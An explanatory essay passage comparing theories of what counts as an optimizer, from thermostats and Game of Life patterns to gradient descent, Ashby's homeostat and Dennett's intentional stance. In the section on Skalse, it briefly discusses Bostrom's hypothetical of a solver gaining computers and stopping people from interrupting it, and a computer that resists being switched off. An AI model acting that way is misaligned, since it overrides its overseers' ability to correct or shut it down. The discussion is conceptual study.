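The researcher Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the essay, found little new in the definition because it matches the standard concept of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time. She considered the phrase "despite perturbations" redundant, since a system that remains in the attractor's basin after a push will still head for the attractor. Flint acknowledged the connection but said he hadn't found out whether the theory covers systems that converge in some respects and not in others. Kosoy replied that covering such systems is completely standard.

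She is right about single pushes. The phrase might add something when disturbances keep coming. A room whose door opens every ten minutes may never reach its resting temperature, even though no single opening takes it out of the basin. Flint doesn't develop this. Defining purpose by convergence is an old idea, and it reminded one reader of 1950s work that drew on Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

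Retargetability is a better candidate for a contribution than the idea of an attractor, because it depends on what slightly altered versions of a system would do, not only on how the system itself behaves. Kosoy's larger complaint is that the definition leaves out learning, which she considers essential to agency.

### How small the target must be

The target set has to be small compared with the basin, but Flint gives no threshold. The reviewer who discussed search with Wentworth asked whether a system would still qualify if its target left out only one of all the possible configurations. It seems more natural to make this a matter of degree. One can measure it in bits by dividing the number of configurations in the basin by the number in the target and taking the base-2 logarithm. Thomas Kwa suggested a measure along these lines in the comments.

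However, the result depends on what one counts. One reader considered a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. With an 8-bit variable, the program reduces 256 possible values to one, for a score of 8 bits. A 64-bit variable raises the score to 64 bits, though the task is no harder. Adding irrelevant parts that always reset to zero would inflate any system's score in the same way.

The choice of basin matters too. A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted, noted that the essay has no criteria for how large the basin and target should be. She saw no reason why the bottle cap's basin shouldn't include water outside the bottle. That water would behave differently with an ordinary cap than with one that lets molecules in but not out. Including that water seems a better way to exclude the bottle cap than making its basin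 equal to its target.

Requiring the basin to be larger than the target can also exclude too much. Another reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position, and which stops caring once anything disturbs it. The AI might go to enormous lengths to protect the position, but it would never restore it. Its basin and target are therefore the same, and it fails the requirement for the same reason the bottle cap does.

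Richard Ngo doubted that a target set is the right idea, because something that tries to travel as fast as possible has a direction but no destination. He also argued that if "evolving towards" the target means getting closer to it, one already needs a ranking of all configurations and could use that instead. Flint worried that every system would then be an optimizing system, because one can always invent a ranking that fits what it does. Ngo replied with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone takes the rock out, nothing happens, so only a ranking that treats all states as equal would fit. Flint accepted this and said that such a ranking should count as zero optimization. Another commenter, ESRogs, pointed out that target sets have the same problem, because one can always call wherever a system ended up its target. Both versions therefore need some limit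 on what can count as a target or ranking.

Ngo drew the stronger conclusion that judging which perturbations are large requires already knowing which part of the system does the optimizing, because switching off a powerful AI is a tiny physical change with a huge effect. He preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs, such as planning towards a goal, even if the definition stays vague.

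The size problem is hardest for things that merely run down, such as a leaf that dries out and turns yellow from almost any starting condition, or a hot rock that cools to the temperature of its surroundings. Flint answered that these targets aren't small. Most ways of arranging a leaf's atoms are disordered, and most ways of distributing energy between a rock and its surroundings give both the same temperature. The same reasoning would exclude the unheated room. It goes from many possible temperatures to one, but that one temperature covers nearly all the possible arrangements of its atoms.

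The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that this also applies to a ball rolling downhill. A fixed amount of energy can keep the ball moving in only a few ways, but it can spread as heat through the ball and the ground in vastly more. If we count arrangements of atoms, the target is therefore larger with the ball at rest at the bottom, so one of Flint's standard examples doesn't qualify. The thermostat doesn't qualify either once the count includes the fuel and the outdoor air. To keep the ball and exclude the leaf, Flint has to describe the ball by its position and the leaf by its atoms, and the essay gives no rule for when to use each description.

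### Why a closed system cannot converge

Flint describes an optimizing system as physically closed, so that nothing enters or leaves. He recognizes that anything sealed in a chamber eventually runs out of power and decays, and he suggests either supplying power from outside or considering only a limited period. Daniel C (2025) explains a more basic problem in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*. The laws of physics are reversible at the microscopic level, so the exact present state determines the exact past, and two different starting states can never lead to the same final state. If a closed system could start in any of a million exact states, it will later be in one of a million exact states, no matter how much time has passed, so considering only a limited period doesn't solve this problem.

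The ball in the valley seems to break this rule because we track only its position. It stops in the same place whether we release it from the left or the right, but the atoms of the ground and the air end up moving differently in each case.

A similar limit applies to coarser descriptions. *Entropy* measures how uncertain we are about a system's state, and Daniel C derives the result that total entropy doesn't fall on average. In a simplified version, divide the exact states into cells of equal size, and let M(x, y) be the probability that a system in cell x moves to cell y in one step. Reversibility preserves the total volume of states, so for any cell y the values of M(x, y) add up to 1 over all the cells x. Let p(x) be the probability that the system starts in x and q(y) the probability that it ends in y. The entropy gained in going from x to y is log p(x) − log q(y), and the average of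 e raised to minus this gain is

Σ p(x) M(x, y) · q(y)/p(x) ≤ Σ q(y) = 1

By a standard inequality, the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. So e raised to minus the average gain is also at most 1, and the average gain can't be negative.

Optimization therefore has to happen in a part of the world, and something outside that part has to take up the information it loses about its starting state. Daniel C lists three ways this can happen. The simplest, which the thermostat uses, is to release waste heat into the surroundings. Rooms that start at 12 and 16 degrees both end at 18, but heating them takes different amounts of fuel, and they lose different amounts of heat through the walls. That heat carries away the information about where each room started.

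Another way is to measure the thing and store the result. Daniel C uses the example of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that works a small door between two halves of a gas container to collect all the particles on one side. With a single particle, the demon's memory starts blank and the particle may be on the left or the right. Afterwards the particle is certainly on the right, but the memory may contain "left" or "right", depending on where the particle started. There are still two possibilities, so the demon has moved one bit of uncertainty from the gas into its memory.

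The last way is to use knowledge the demon already has. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the demon's memory already matches the particle's position, so it holds "left" when the particle is on the left and "right" when it is on the right. The particle and the memory each have one bit of entropy, but they share that bit, so the total is one. When the demon moves the particle to the right, the particle's entropy falls to zero, the memory's stays at one and the total is unchanged. This time nothing else has to become more uncertain, but the demon uses up the mutual information between its memory and the particle.

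Kwa had suggested a repair to Flint's definition that fits this account. The definition should assume a place to send entropy as well as a power source, and a system that achieves a certain number of bits of optimization has to send at least that many bits of entropy there. This makes the definition consistent with physics. It also requires specifying which part of the world converges, as Flint does in one of his own formulations, which refers to "some part of the universe". The definition therefore needs an object of optimization, though it still doesn't need an engine.

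Daniel C's post is also relevant to how to measure the target. The usual definition of entropy depends on a probability distribution, and so apparently on an observer's beliefs. He prefers to use the length of the shortest computer program that describes a state. If a thousand gas particles alternate between left and right, the demon can store a short rule instead of a thousand separate bits, whatever anyone believed beforehand. This makes the measure less dependent on the observer, though someone still has to choose how to divide the world into coarse states.

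### Optimizing systems in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) makes Flint's ideas more precise in a world where the rules do let different states lead to the same next state. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A board with one live cell and an empty board both lead to an empty board, so the rules aren't reversible.

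Krakovna and Kumar represent a possible optimizer as a pattern of live cells. They insert it into another pattern, the *context*, which represents its surroundings. The target, called a *property*, is a set of boards. A pattern is robust for a property within a set of contexts if the board eventually reaches that property from every context in the set. The pattern's basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this is true.

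They match several of Flint's examples to well-known patterns. A *block*, four live cells in a square, stays as it is unless something hits it, as the bottle cap does. A *glider* travels diagonally across the board and doesn't return to its path after a collision, which matches the coasting satellite. An *eater* absorbs gliders that come towards it and ends up alone on the board, so they count it as an optimizing system comparable to the ball in a valley. For the ball with a robot, they imagine a mobile eater that searches for other patterns to consume.

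One advantage of this setting is that the starting context can include a perturbation, such as a glider that will hit the pattern after a hundred steps, without any outside intervention. Krakovna and Kumar acknowledge that this leaves out other kinds of interference, such as someone changing the board during a run.

The size problem remains because they don't settle on a measure. They consider measuring a property by the number of boards that have it, the number of live cells, the area those cells cover or the length of the shortest program that describes it. They also had to correct their example of the empty board as an optimizing system. They had counted it because small groups of cells that can't survive die out and leave it empty again, but then realized that any finite pattern recovers in the same way if such cells appear far enough from it. By this standard, every finite pattern would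 qualify. One commenter was happy to accept that. He compared it to two distant planets that will soon collide whatever people do on Earth, and said one can analyse the planets and the people as separate systems.

To count a pattern as retargetable, Krakovna and Kumar require that a small change can make it robust for each of several different properties in the same contexts. A *glider gun*, which keeps producing gliders, meets this condition because turning it sends the gliders to another quarter of the board. So does a pattern that works as a general-purpose computer, because a different input gives a different output.

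They suspect that a pattern can't easily be both robust and retargetable. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, something in its surroundings might make that change by accident, as when a stray glider alters the computer's input. A thermostat has the same weakness. If its owner sets the dial to 22 degrees and a child turns it to 30, the system will heat the room towards 30 just as reliably.

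## The view that search and control are two kinds of optimization

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition of an optimizer includes the program that scores heater settings and excludes the thermostat. He thinks both optimize, but in such different ways that using one word for both causes mistakes. He calls what the program does selection and what the thermostat does control. He describes the two through examples because he has no formal definition of either.

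### Many trials or one path

A selector can test many candidates before choosing one. In simulated annealing, Demski's standard case, trying one candidate doesn't change how good the others are, and trying bad ones does no harm because only the final output matters. The simplest selector is a filter that accepts some things and rejects the rest, but it is weak because it works for only one round.

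A controller steers along the one path it takes. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't try several routes and keep the best. Each turn affects where it can go next, and by the time anyone knows whether the missile will hit, it is too late to correct its course. The routes it didn't take are *counterfactual*, meaning that they are only what would have happened if it had steered differently.

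This makes a controller harder to measure. Yudkowsky had proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. The program with a list of six heater settings picks the best one, which a random choice would do one time in six, so it achieves log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The proportional thermostat has no such list, so someone has to supply the alternatives. When it is 0 outside, the thermostat leaves the room 2 degrees short of its target. That is better than no heater, which leaves the room 20 degrees short, but worse than constant heating at u = 2, which reaches the target exactly. Nothing in the thermostat determines which comparison is right. A controller also doesn't have to contain an objective function, so the person measuring it may have to supply that too.

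### Where the line falls

Demski tries several ways to state the difference more exactly, and finds a case that troubles each.

The quality of feedback is one candidate for the difference between selection and control, but it doesn't fit every case. A selector can find out how good an option is before committing to it, and a controller can't. If evaluating an option required unlimited resources, a selector would have to output something untested and would become a controller. But some searches have poor feedback. *Stochastic gradient descent*, the version of gradient descent that trains most neural networks, estimates the slope from a small random sample of the data. A chess program can't feasibly calculate the true value of a move, so it looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates the rest. Demski still calls both selection. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer would have perfect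 feedback and would still be a controller.

One reader thought Demski had the relationship backwards, and that people search only when they don't know enough to control. For example, the best way to heat a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F is to leave the heater on until the water is warm enough, so there is no point in trying out patterns of switching it on and off. Demski answered that search is especially useful in chess, even though the rules are completely known and nothing is hidden or random. The reader's point holds where someone has worked out a formula for the best action, but knowing how a system behaves doesn't always provide one.

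For Demski, a problem can be one of control even if no choice changes the value of later ones. That effect might distinguish chess, where a move changes which moves are available next, from simulated annealing, where testing one candidate leaves the rest as they were. Demski's counterexample is the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem about a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Pulling one lever doesn't affect any machine, but Demski considers this a control problem because the gambler gets the result of every pull. Suppose one machine pays out 40% of the time and another 60%. Someone who tests each machine 50 times before recommending one loses only time. A gambler who does the same with real money wins about 50 times, instead of the 60 or so expected from playing only the better machine.

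That suggests a distinction between *offline* optimization, where only the end result counts, and *online* optimization, where every outcome along the way counts. Engineers hesitate to train a neural network on a live website, because stochastic gradient descent can make the network much worse for a while before making it better. Demski calls this the best definition so far, but he gives evolution as a counterexample. He regards it as obviously a selection process, although it never stops to deliver a final output.

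The counterexample depends on that intuition, which one reader doubted. The reader pointed out that natural selection can only modify existing organisms, that an organism's success depends on what evolved before it, and that there is no final output. Of the features Demski lists for a selector, the reader found only direct feedback clearly applied. Demski had dealt with the first objection by treating small modifications as a search through a shorter list. The other two objections remain, so one could just as easily keep the offline definition and reclassify evolution.

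### Two kinds of system or two kinds of analysis

Demski's last attempt at the distinction is about how people describe systems. Calling a system a selector describes what happens inside it, where it tries and evaluates a set of options, while calling it a controller describes how effective it is, whatever happens inside. This roughly separates the approach of Hubinger and colleagues from Flint's.

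The distinction is hard to apply because any system can be described either way. A training algorithm is a selector, but researchers view it from outside when they ask how well the one network it produced does on new data. They can also analyse a controller from inside by looking for parts that act as beliefs, goals or plans. A chess program needs both kinds of analysis, because it has one chance to play well in a game against a person, but between moves it examines many continuations that it can discard. Demski therefore suspects that "selection" and "control" distinguish kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object, though he ends the essay "still somewhat confused".

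A co-author of "Risks from Learned Optimization" agreed that search and control are kinds of analysis. On this reading, one finds a mesa-objective by analysing a trained model as a selector, and a behavioural objective by analysing it as a controller. He said the paper focused on selectors because a selector given a very unfamiliar input will still pick something that scores well on its objective, while a controller may stop working. He had little confidence in this argument. He thought a distinction based on behaviour would be better, since behaviour is what causes harm, but he and his co-authors hadn't found one.

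The room with the open window shows the limits of his argument. As he would predict, the search program picked the setting that scored best on its objective, but the thermostat kept the room warmer. In unfamiliar conditions, a selector's choices may stay consistent with its objective even if the results do not.

The two kinds also occur inside each other. A chess program is a controller that uses a selector to choose each move. A sophisticated search also contains something like a controller. If every test takes a week, the search has to choose which candidate to test next, and it can't recover a week spent on a useless candidate. Some algorithms build a model of how good the untested candidates are likely to be, and could even search that model for the most informative test.

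Richard Ngo adds another layer of nesting in *On Goal-Models* (2026). A rocket fixed on a target only has to check whether it is on course and adjust. A high-school student who wants to run a major company is too far from the goal to steer towards it, and first has to select a plan. Ngo suggests that control also guides this selection, because people get their criteria for selecting from a further control process in which they keep adjusting their lives to fit an idea of who they are.

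A commenter replied that the student is still a controller in Demski's sense, because the student gets only one career. He compared this with a dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for her coach and enters the coach's favorite in a competition. She has tried every option and only has to guess whether the judges share the coach's taste, while the student has to predict almost everything. For this commenter, the difference between selection and control is how much the optimizer has to predict using a model of the world.

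### Searching the map and searching the territory

In 2021, Wentworth distinguished two kinds of optimization, search in the map and search in the territory, and he thought this was usually the right distinction underlying Demski's. Search in the map compares or adjusts things in a model, as a route planner or a person making plans does. Search in the territory works directly on things in the world, as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile does.

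His example is finding the rock in a pile whose mass is closest to that of a reference weight without exceeding it. Someone could do this with a balance that shows only which of two objects is heavier. They would take the rocks one at a time, discard any that outweighs the reference, and compare each of the others with the best rock so far, keeping the heavier. The rock left at the end is the answer, even though they never learn its mass.

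Alternatively, one could weigh the reference and every rock on a scale that gives numbers, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and apply the same procedure to them. Suppose the reference weighs 500 grams and the rocks weigh 430, 510, 480 and 350. Either way, 430 becomes the best so far, 510 is too heavy, 480 replaces 430, and 350 is lighter than 480. The only extra step with the spreadsheet is going back to the pile to find the 480-gram rock.

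A map is worth making if one can reuse it. With 100 rocks, the balance method takes up to 199 comparisons for each reference weight, so 50 reference weights could take 9,950. The spreadsheet needs 100 weighings for the rocks and one for each reference weight, or 150 in total. It can also be used to answer other questions, such as which rocks together weigh two kilograms. One could also save work without a map by laying out the rocks in order of weight, but that requires being able to move them, and most things people want to optimize are harder to rearrange than rows in a spreadsheet. The map also has to contain the right information, since, as a reader pointed out, a list of weights doesn't help one find the most beautiful rock.

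A method that uses a map can fail when the map is wrong. Suppose the scale drifts after weighing the reference and reads 15 grams too low. It then records the 510-gram rock as 495, and the spreadsheet picks a rock that is too heavy. Someone could also mistype a number or pick up the wrong rock at the end. The balance method depends only on the balance. For the same reason, the thermostat handled the open window better than the search program did, and feedback controllers often work well with an inaccurate model or none.

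One objection is that maps are physical too. A spreadsheet is a pattern of charges in a computer, so both methods process information stored in matter and differ only in where it is stored. That difference matters because changing a number in the spreadsheet doesn't change the rock, so the spreadsheet can be inaccurate. A balance uses the rock itself, without a separate record that could be wrong. Wentworth leaves open the harder problem of how to recognize an unlabelled map, for example inside a brain or a neural network.

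A more damaging objection is that he never defines "search". Sorting rocks on a balance is explicit search, because it compares candidates and keeps the better one. A thermostat doesn't compare candidates, so calling its operation a search in the territory assumes that control is a kind of search, which is the point in question. It is clearer to ask separately whether a system compares candidates and whether it works on a model or on the world.

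Wentworth's distinction also doesn't fully match Demski's. Evolution tests real organisms in real environments, so it works in the territory, although Demski considers it a selector.

### Whether every search is also an optimizing system

*Two senses of "optimizer"* describes systems that optimize in only one of Skalse's senses. A *linear program solver* optimizes in the computational sense. It finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints, for example to find the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with limited materials. But it doesn't optimize its environment. If someone connected its outputs to a robot's controls, there would be no reason to expect the robot to push the world in any particular direction unless they had designed the connection carefully.

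For the opposite case, Skalse uses a simple reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards. It keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and eventually steers its environment reliably. Skalse says the agent runs no internal optimization algorithm. This is debatable, since many such agents choose each action by looking up the scores of all available actions and taking the highest, which is a very short search. The proportional thermostat is a clearer example.

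Skalse wants to keep the two senses of optimization apart because some arguments shift from one to the other. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggests that software built only to find solutions might start to plan its own search, and that the plan might include getting more computers and stopping people from interrupting it. Skalse objects that Bostrom doesn't explain why a powerful solver would start to steer the outside world. One reader agreed that a solver wouldn't generally turn itself into a system that does this, but pointed out that a training process could make that change by modifying the program.

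Other readers argued that the distinction fails because a computer is part of the world, so a solver also optimizes its environment, namely its own memory. Skalse answers by comparing a computer that solves linear programs very quickly with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The two differ in kind rather than in power, since the first might be the better solver. Both affect their surroundings, if only by warming the room, but only the second tries to steer them. Flint's test of interfering with a system separates the two. If someone reaches for the power switch, only the second computer tries to stop them.

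Adam Shimi, the reviewer who argued that every internal search is also an optimizing system in Flint's sense, prefers not to use Demski's "control". He instead divides optimization into internal and external, with internal a subset of external. He answered Wentworth's objection about false models by saying that the search still drives the computer's memory towards an answer if it converges.

This keeps the claim true by changing what the system is supposed to optimize. Shimi acknowledged that this might not be what people want from the concept, and suggested also checking whether the target restricts anything outside the system. With that condition added, the subset claim fails, because internal search and external optimization overlap but neither contains the other. The search program in the room with the open window searches without achieving its target outside itself, the thermostat steers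 without searching, and a good chess program does both.

### Gradient descent as a feedback rule

Gradient descent updates its estimate by a fixed feedback rule, though optimization textbooks present it as a way of searching for a minimum. *A Backstepping Framework for Unconstrained Accelerated Optimization Algorithms* (2026) writes this rule as a control loop. The current estimate x is the state. The controller takes x as input and outputs u = −∇f(x), the negative of the slope, and the next estimate is x + ηu, where η is the step size.

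To compare this with a thermostat, consider a perfectly insulated room whose thermostat measures the temperature at regular intervals and each time corrects a fifth of the gap to 20. From 15 degrees, the room goes to 16, then 16.8. Gradient descent on (x − 20)² with a step size of 0.1 has the update

x − 0.1 × 2(x − 20) = x + 0.2(20 − x)

From x = 15 it also goes to 16, then 16.8, by the same calculation.

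The step size therefore acts like a controller's gain. Each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1 the error shrinks by 20% with each step, and with η = 0.5 it disappears in one step. At 0.9 the estimate overshoots each time but still approaches 20, and at 1.1 the error grows by 20% with each step. *Tannenbaum's gain-margin optimization meets Polyak's heavy-ball algorithm* (2024) explains that, in general, gradient descent converges exactly when the corresponding feedback loop is stable.

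Engineers don't agree on which part of the loop to call the controller. The backstepping paper uses the term for the slope calculation. *A Passivity-Based Analysis of First-Order Momentum-Based Methods* (2026) studies faster versions that also remember the previous estimate, and uses it for the part that updates the estimates. Both descriptions are mathematically sound, which supports Demski's suspicion that "control" can be a way of analysing a system.

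One can also move gradient descent out of the map. *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization* (2019) starts with a gradient method that uses a model to predict where a physical system will settle, and replaces the prediction with a measurement. In the heated room, the model predicts that heating at u will bring the temperature to T_out + 10u. To minimize the squared distance between this prediction and 20, the method changes u at the rate

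du/dt = −ε × 20 × (T_out + 10u − 20)

where ε sets the speed. Now replace the predicted temperature with the thermometer's reading T:

du/dt = 20ε × (20 − T)

This is the thermostat's integral term. With ε = 0.01, its coefficient is 0.2, the same as in the earlier example. If someone opens the window, the version that uses predictions stays at u = 2 and the room settles at 10 degrees. The version that uses measurements keeps raising u until u reaches 4 and the room is at 20 degrees. This second version still uses one fact from the model, that more heating makes the room warmer.

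Controlling the real room instead of a model of it creates a new problem, because the room takes time to respond. The predicted temperature changes as soon as u does, but the thermometer reading lags behind. If the room starts at 0 degrees with the heater off, the version that uses measurements keeps increasing the heat while the room catches up, and the temperature peaks at about 34 degrees after seven hours. Changing the heating eighty times more slowly would prevent the overshoot. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which the objective has two equally good minima. When the method is run as pure mathematics from a given starting point, it reaches the same minimum no matter how fast it adjusts. When it is connected to a physical system and started from the same point, it may reach either minimum or diverge, depending on the gain,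 which sets the speed of adjustment.

Comparing candidates and working on a model are therefore independent of each other:

| | Works on a model | Works on the world |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit search | Scoring six predicted temperatures | Comparing rocks on a balance |
| Fixed feedback rule | Gradient descent on a predicted temperature | Thermostat with an integral term |

Gradient descent is also selection by Demski's criterion that only the final estimate counts, but this is harder to defend if selection requires competing options. Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* (2026) instead divides optimization into processes that predict how to achieve an outcome and processes that select whatever has achieved it. He puts gradient descent in the selective group with bacteria that develop resistance to antibiotics, and tree search in the predictive group with a hacker looking for a way into a system.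 A reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, rejects nothing and involves no real competition. Another replied that it can be seen as choosing between all the small steps it could take. But the algorithm never lists those steps, and if describing its one move as a choice were enough, the thermostat would be a selector too.

### The homeostat

In 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that combined a feedback loop with trial and error. His *homeostat* had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet. Each unit sent the others a current that depended on how far its magnet had turned from the centre, and these currents pushed the other magnets. Depending on how the connections were set, the magnets either returned to the centre after a small push or swung further and further away.

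The machine could change these settings. Each unit had a switch with 25 positions, which gave 390,625 combinations, and Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers. When a magnet turned about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the unit's switch moved to its next position. The switch kept moving until the machine reached a combination that brought the magnets back toward the centre.

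In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed a connection, so that its corrections made the error worse. The magnet swung out, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three new settings failed before a fourth worked. In another test, he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which made the machine unstable until it found stable settings. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because those settings worked only with the fibre in place.

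He compared the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. An ordinary automatic pilot connected to the wing flaps the wrong way round keeps making a small roll larger. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but would then change its settings until it found some that levelled the aircraft.

*A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, which describes a later version on wheels, calls this process a random search for a stable combination. The process minimally meets the definition of explicit search, because the machine generates candidates one at a time, scores each as pass or fail, and keeps the first that passes. It never ranks candidates and has no model in which to test them. If one setting in ten were stable, a random search would fail nine times on average before finding one. Those failures could cause a crash if the machine were controlling an aircraft,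 whereas in a simulation they would only use computing time. The homeostat therefore tries many options, as a selector does, but each trial has real consequences, as it does for a controller.

Ashby also noticed that the machine looks different depending on which parts one watches. An observer who watches only the four magnets sees the machine adopt and reject one pattern of behaviour after another until it reaches a stable one. If the observer also tracks the four switches, all of this follows a single unchanging rule, by which the present positions of the magnets and switches determine what happens next.

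## The view that "optimizer" is a way of describing and predicting a system

Ashby's two observers describe the same homeostat differently, and neither is wrong. Yudkowsky defines optimization in a way that also depends on the observer. On his account, a process optimizes if its outcome is easier to predict by supposing that it aims at a target than by following its steps. A thermostat could then be an optimizer for its owner, who knows only the dial setting, but not for an engineer who knows the equation for the room's temperature.

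### Optimization power in bits

The measure that Demski found hard to apply to a controller comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes by preference, then find the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would occur without any optimization. The *optimization power* in bits is

log₂(1 / probability of doing as well or better by chance)

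An outcome that chance would equal or beat half the time scores 1 bit. A one-in-a-million outcome scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits, because doubling 1 about twenty times gives a million. The logarithm keeps the scores manageable, since many outcomes are far less probable than one in a million. For example, someone would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

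Suppose the proportional thermostat has settled the room at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside. If temperatures closer to 20 are better, anything from 18 to 22 is at least as good as the actual result. The score then depends on what "by chance" means.

| What would happen by chance | Probability of 18 to 22 degrees | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant heating, random between u = 0 and u = 2.5 | 16% | 2.6 bits |
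| Constant heating, random between u = 0 and u = 10 | 4% | 4.6 bits |
| A proportional rule with a random gain between 0 and 1.8 | 50% | 1 bit |
| No heating | 0 | Infinite |

The room is at 18 degrees in every row. Imagining a random heater four times as powerful adds 2 bits to the thermostat's score without changing anything in the room. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a similar ambiguity in the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers can regard all its wins as the result of writing one program, but the machine still has to find good moves in every game.

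The score also depends on the preferences one assumes. Suppose an observer wrongly thinks the target is 18 and sees the room within a tenth of a degree of it. The chance of coming that close is 0.8% under the first baseline, so the thermostat scores 7 bits, which is more than it scores with the right target.

Yudkowsky illustrates the same problem with a coin. Thirty flips produce a random-looking string of heads and tails, and someone suggests that a mind wanted exactly that string. The chance of getting it was one in 2³⁰, so hitting it would count as 30 bits of optimization. But specifying the string also takes 30 bits, so supposing a mind wanted it doesn't shorten the description of what happened. He requires that a description stating the target and the optimizer's power be shorter overall than one without them.

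He also requires that no better description leaves out the target. If a coin always comes up heads, we don't need to add that heads is its target. Describing a system by its target is most useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the intermediate steps in detail, because so many things might disturb the system along the way.

One reader objected that the score alone is poor evidence that an optimizer exists, because it leaves out how likely the result would be if there were one. If any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of only 10 bits counts against there being one, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. Another reader objected that the measure ignores the number of trials, so a program that finds an answer after a million guesses scores the same as one that finds it immediately. This is a limitation for comparing methods, but the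 measure is meant to describe results.

### A chess engine and a ball on a mountain

Yudkowsky's LessWrong entry *Optimization*, as revised on 28 May 2026, uses chess to explain the predictive view. Someone playing a stronger opponent, such as the chess engine Stockfish or the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, generally can't predict the opponent's next move but can still predict who will win.

By contrast, to predict where a ball rolling down a rugged mountain will stop, one should follow the local slope and the ball's momentum until it gets stuck in a pit. Assuming that the ball chooses its direction to avoid pits and reach the bottom quickly would give the wrong answer. The entry therefore treats Stockfish as more of an optimizer than the ball, even though one could in principle know Stockfish's workings in more detail.

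A thermostat falls somewhere between them. Its owner doesn't know when people will open doors, and so can't predict how hard the heater will be working at three in the afternoon, but can predict that the room will be near 20 degrees. With the proportional rule, an engineer who knows the equation can make the more accurate prediction of 18 degrees on a freezing day, and so has little reason to suppose a target. With the integral term, the owner's prediction of 20 is correct whenever the room settles, although the engineer can also predict how long that will take.

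The entry also says that an optimization process reaches improbable states "by searching for actions and plans" that it predicts will hit a target, which implies that optimizers must search. The search view and the prediction view classify the systems in the heated room differently. Assuming a target of 20 lets us predict the integral thermostat's behavior well, though it doesn't search, but the same assumption fails to predict what the search program does when the window is open. The sentence about plans can't be a strict requirement, because the entry counts natural selection as an optimizer and natural selection doesn't predict anything.

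### Dennett's thermostat

Yudkowsky takes the term *intentional stance* from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes it from two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the *physical stance* means using the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from an alarm clock's setting when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium, predicting what it will do requires the physical stance.

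Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do what serves those wants. For example, they would predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if doing so would lose its rook. Dennett's simplest case is the thermostat, which will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room has reached the desired temperature.

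Dennett doesn't think we learn much about thermostats from this. The same device with a different sensor and output could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to temperature. A device that could also recognize shivering people, choose its fuel and check the weather stripping would be much harder to adapt to another job, and a description in terms of heating would fit it more closely. He sees a gradual progression from thermostats to human beings, with no "magic moment" when a system starts to represent the world.

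A lectern seems to pass Dennett's test too, since we can predict that it will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that this adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit.

One objection to this reply is that an engineer doesn't need the intentional stance for a thermostat either, and that a clever enough physicist wouldn't need it for people. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict everything on Wall Street by calculating the motion of every particle. Dennett thinks these Martians would still miss something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they wouldn't understand what had happened unless they also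 saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

Yudkowsky and Dennett disagree about what a better predictor would show. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to treat a human as an optimizer, and calls the criterion epistemic, meaning it concerns what an observer knows. Dennett holds that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. In the thermostat's case, the objective pattern is that many different sequences of weather and open doors lead to almost the same temperature. Flint tests for this pattern by disturbing a system, so Dennett's version of the predictive view is closer than Yudkowsky's to the view that reliable convergence is enough for optimization.

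Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wants a stricter test that would exclude the thermostat. He allows talk of goals only where it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal might get food by many different movements, in response to many different sights and smells, with only food linking the episodes. But if an animal brings its tentacles to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, that one rule covers every episode, and supposing that the animal wants food adds nothing. The same is true of a thermostat that closes a switch whenever the temperature falls below 65°F.

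Bennett's condition explains why many people object to saying that a thermostat wants something. It is less clear that the condition should determine whether the thermostat optimizes. A single rule explains all the thermostat's actions, but knowing the rule isn't enough to predict that they will keep the room warm. That also depends on the room and on how the heater is connected. If the heater were connected backwards, the same rule would cool the room when it was cold.

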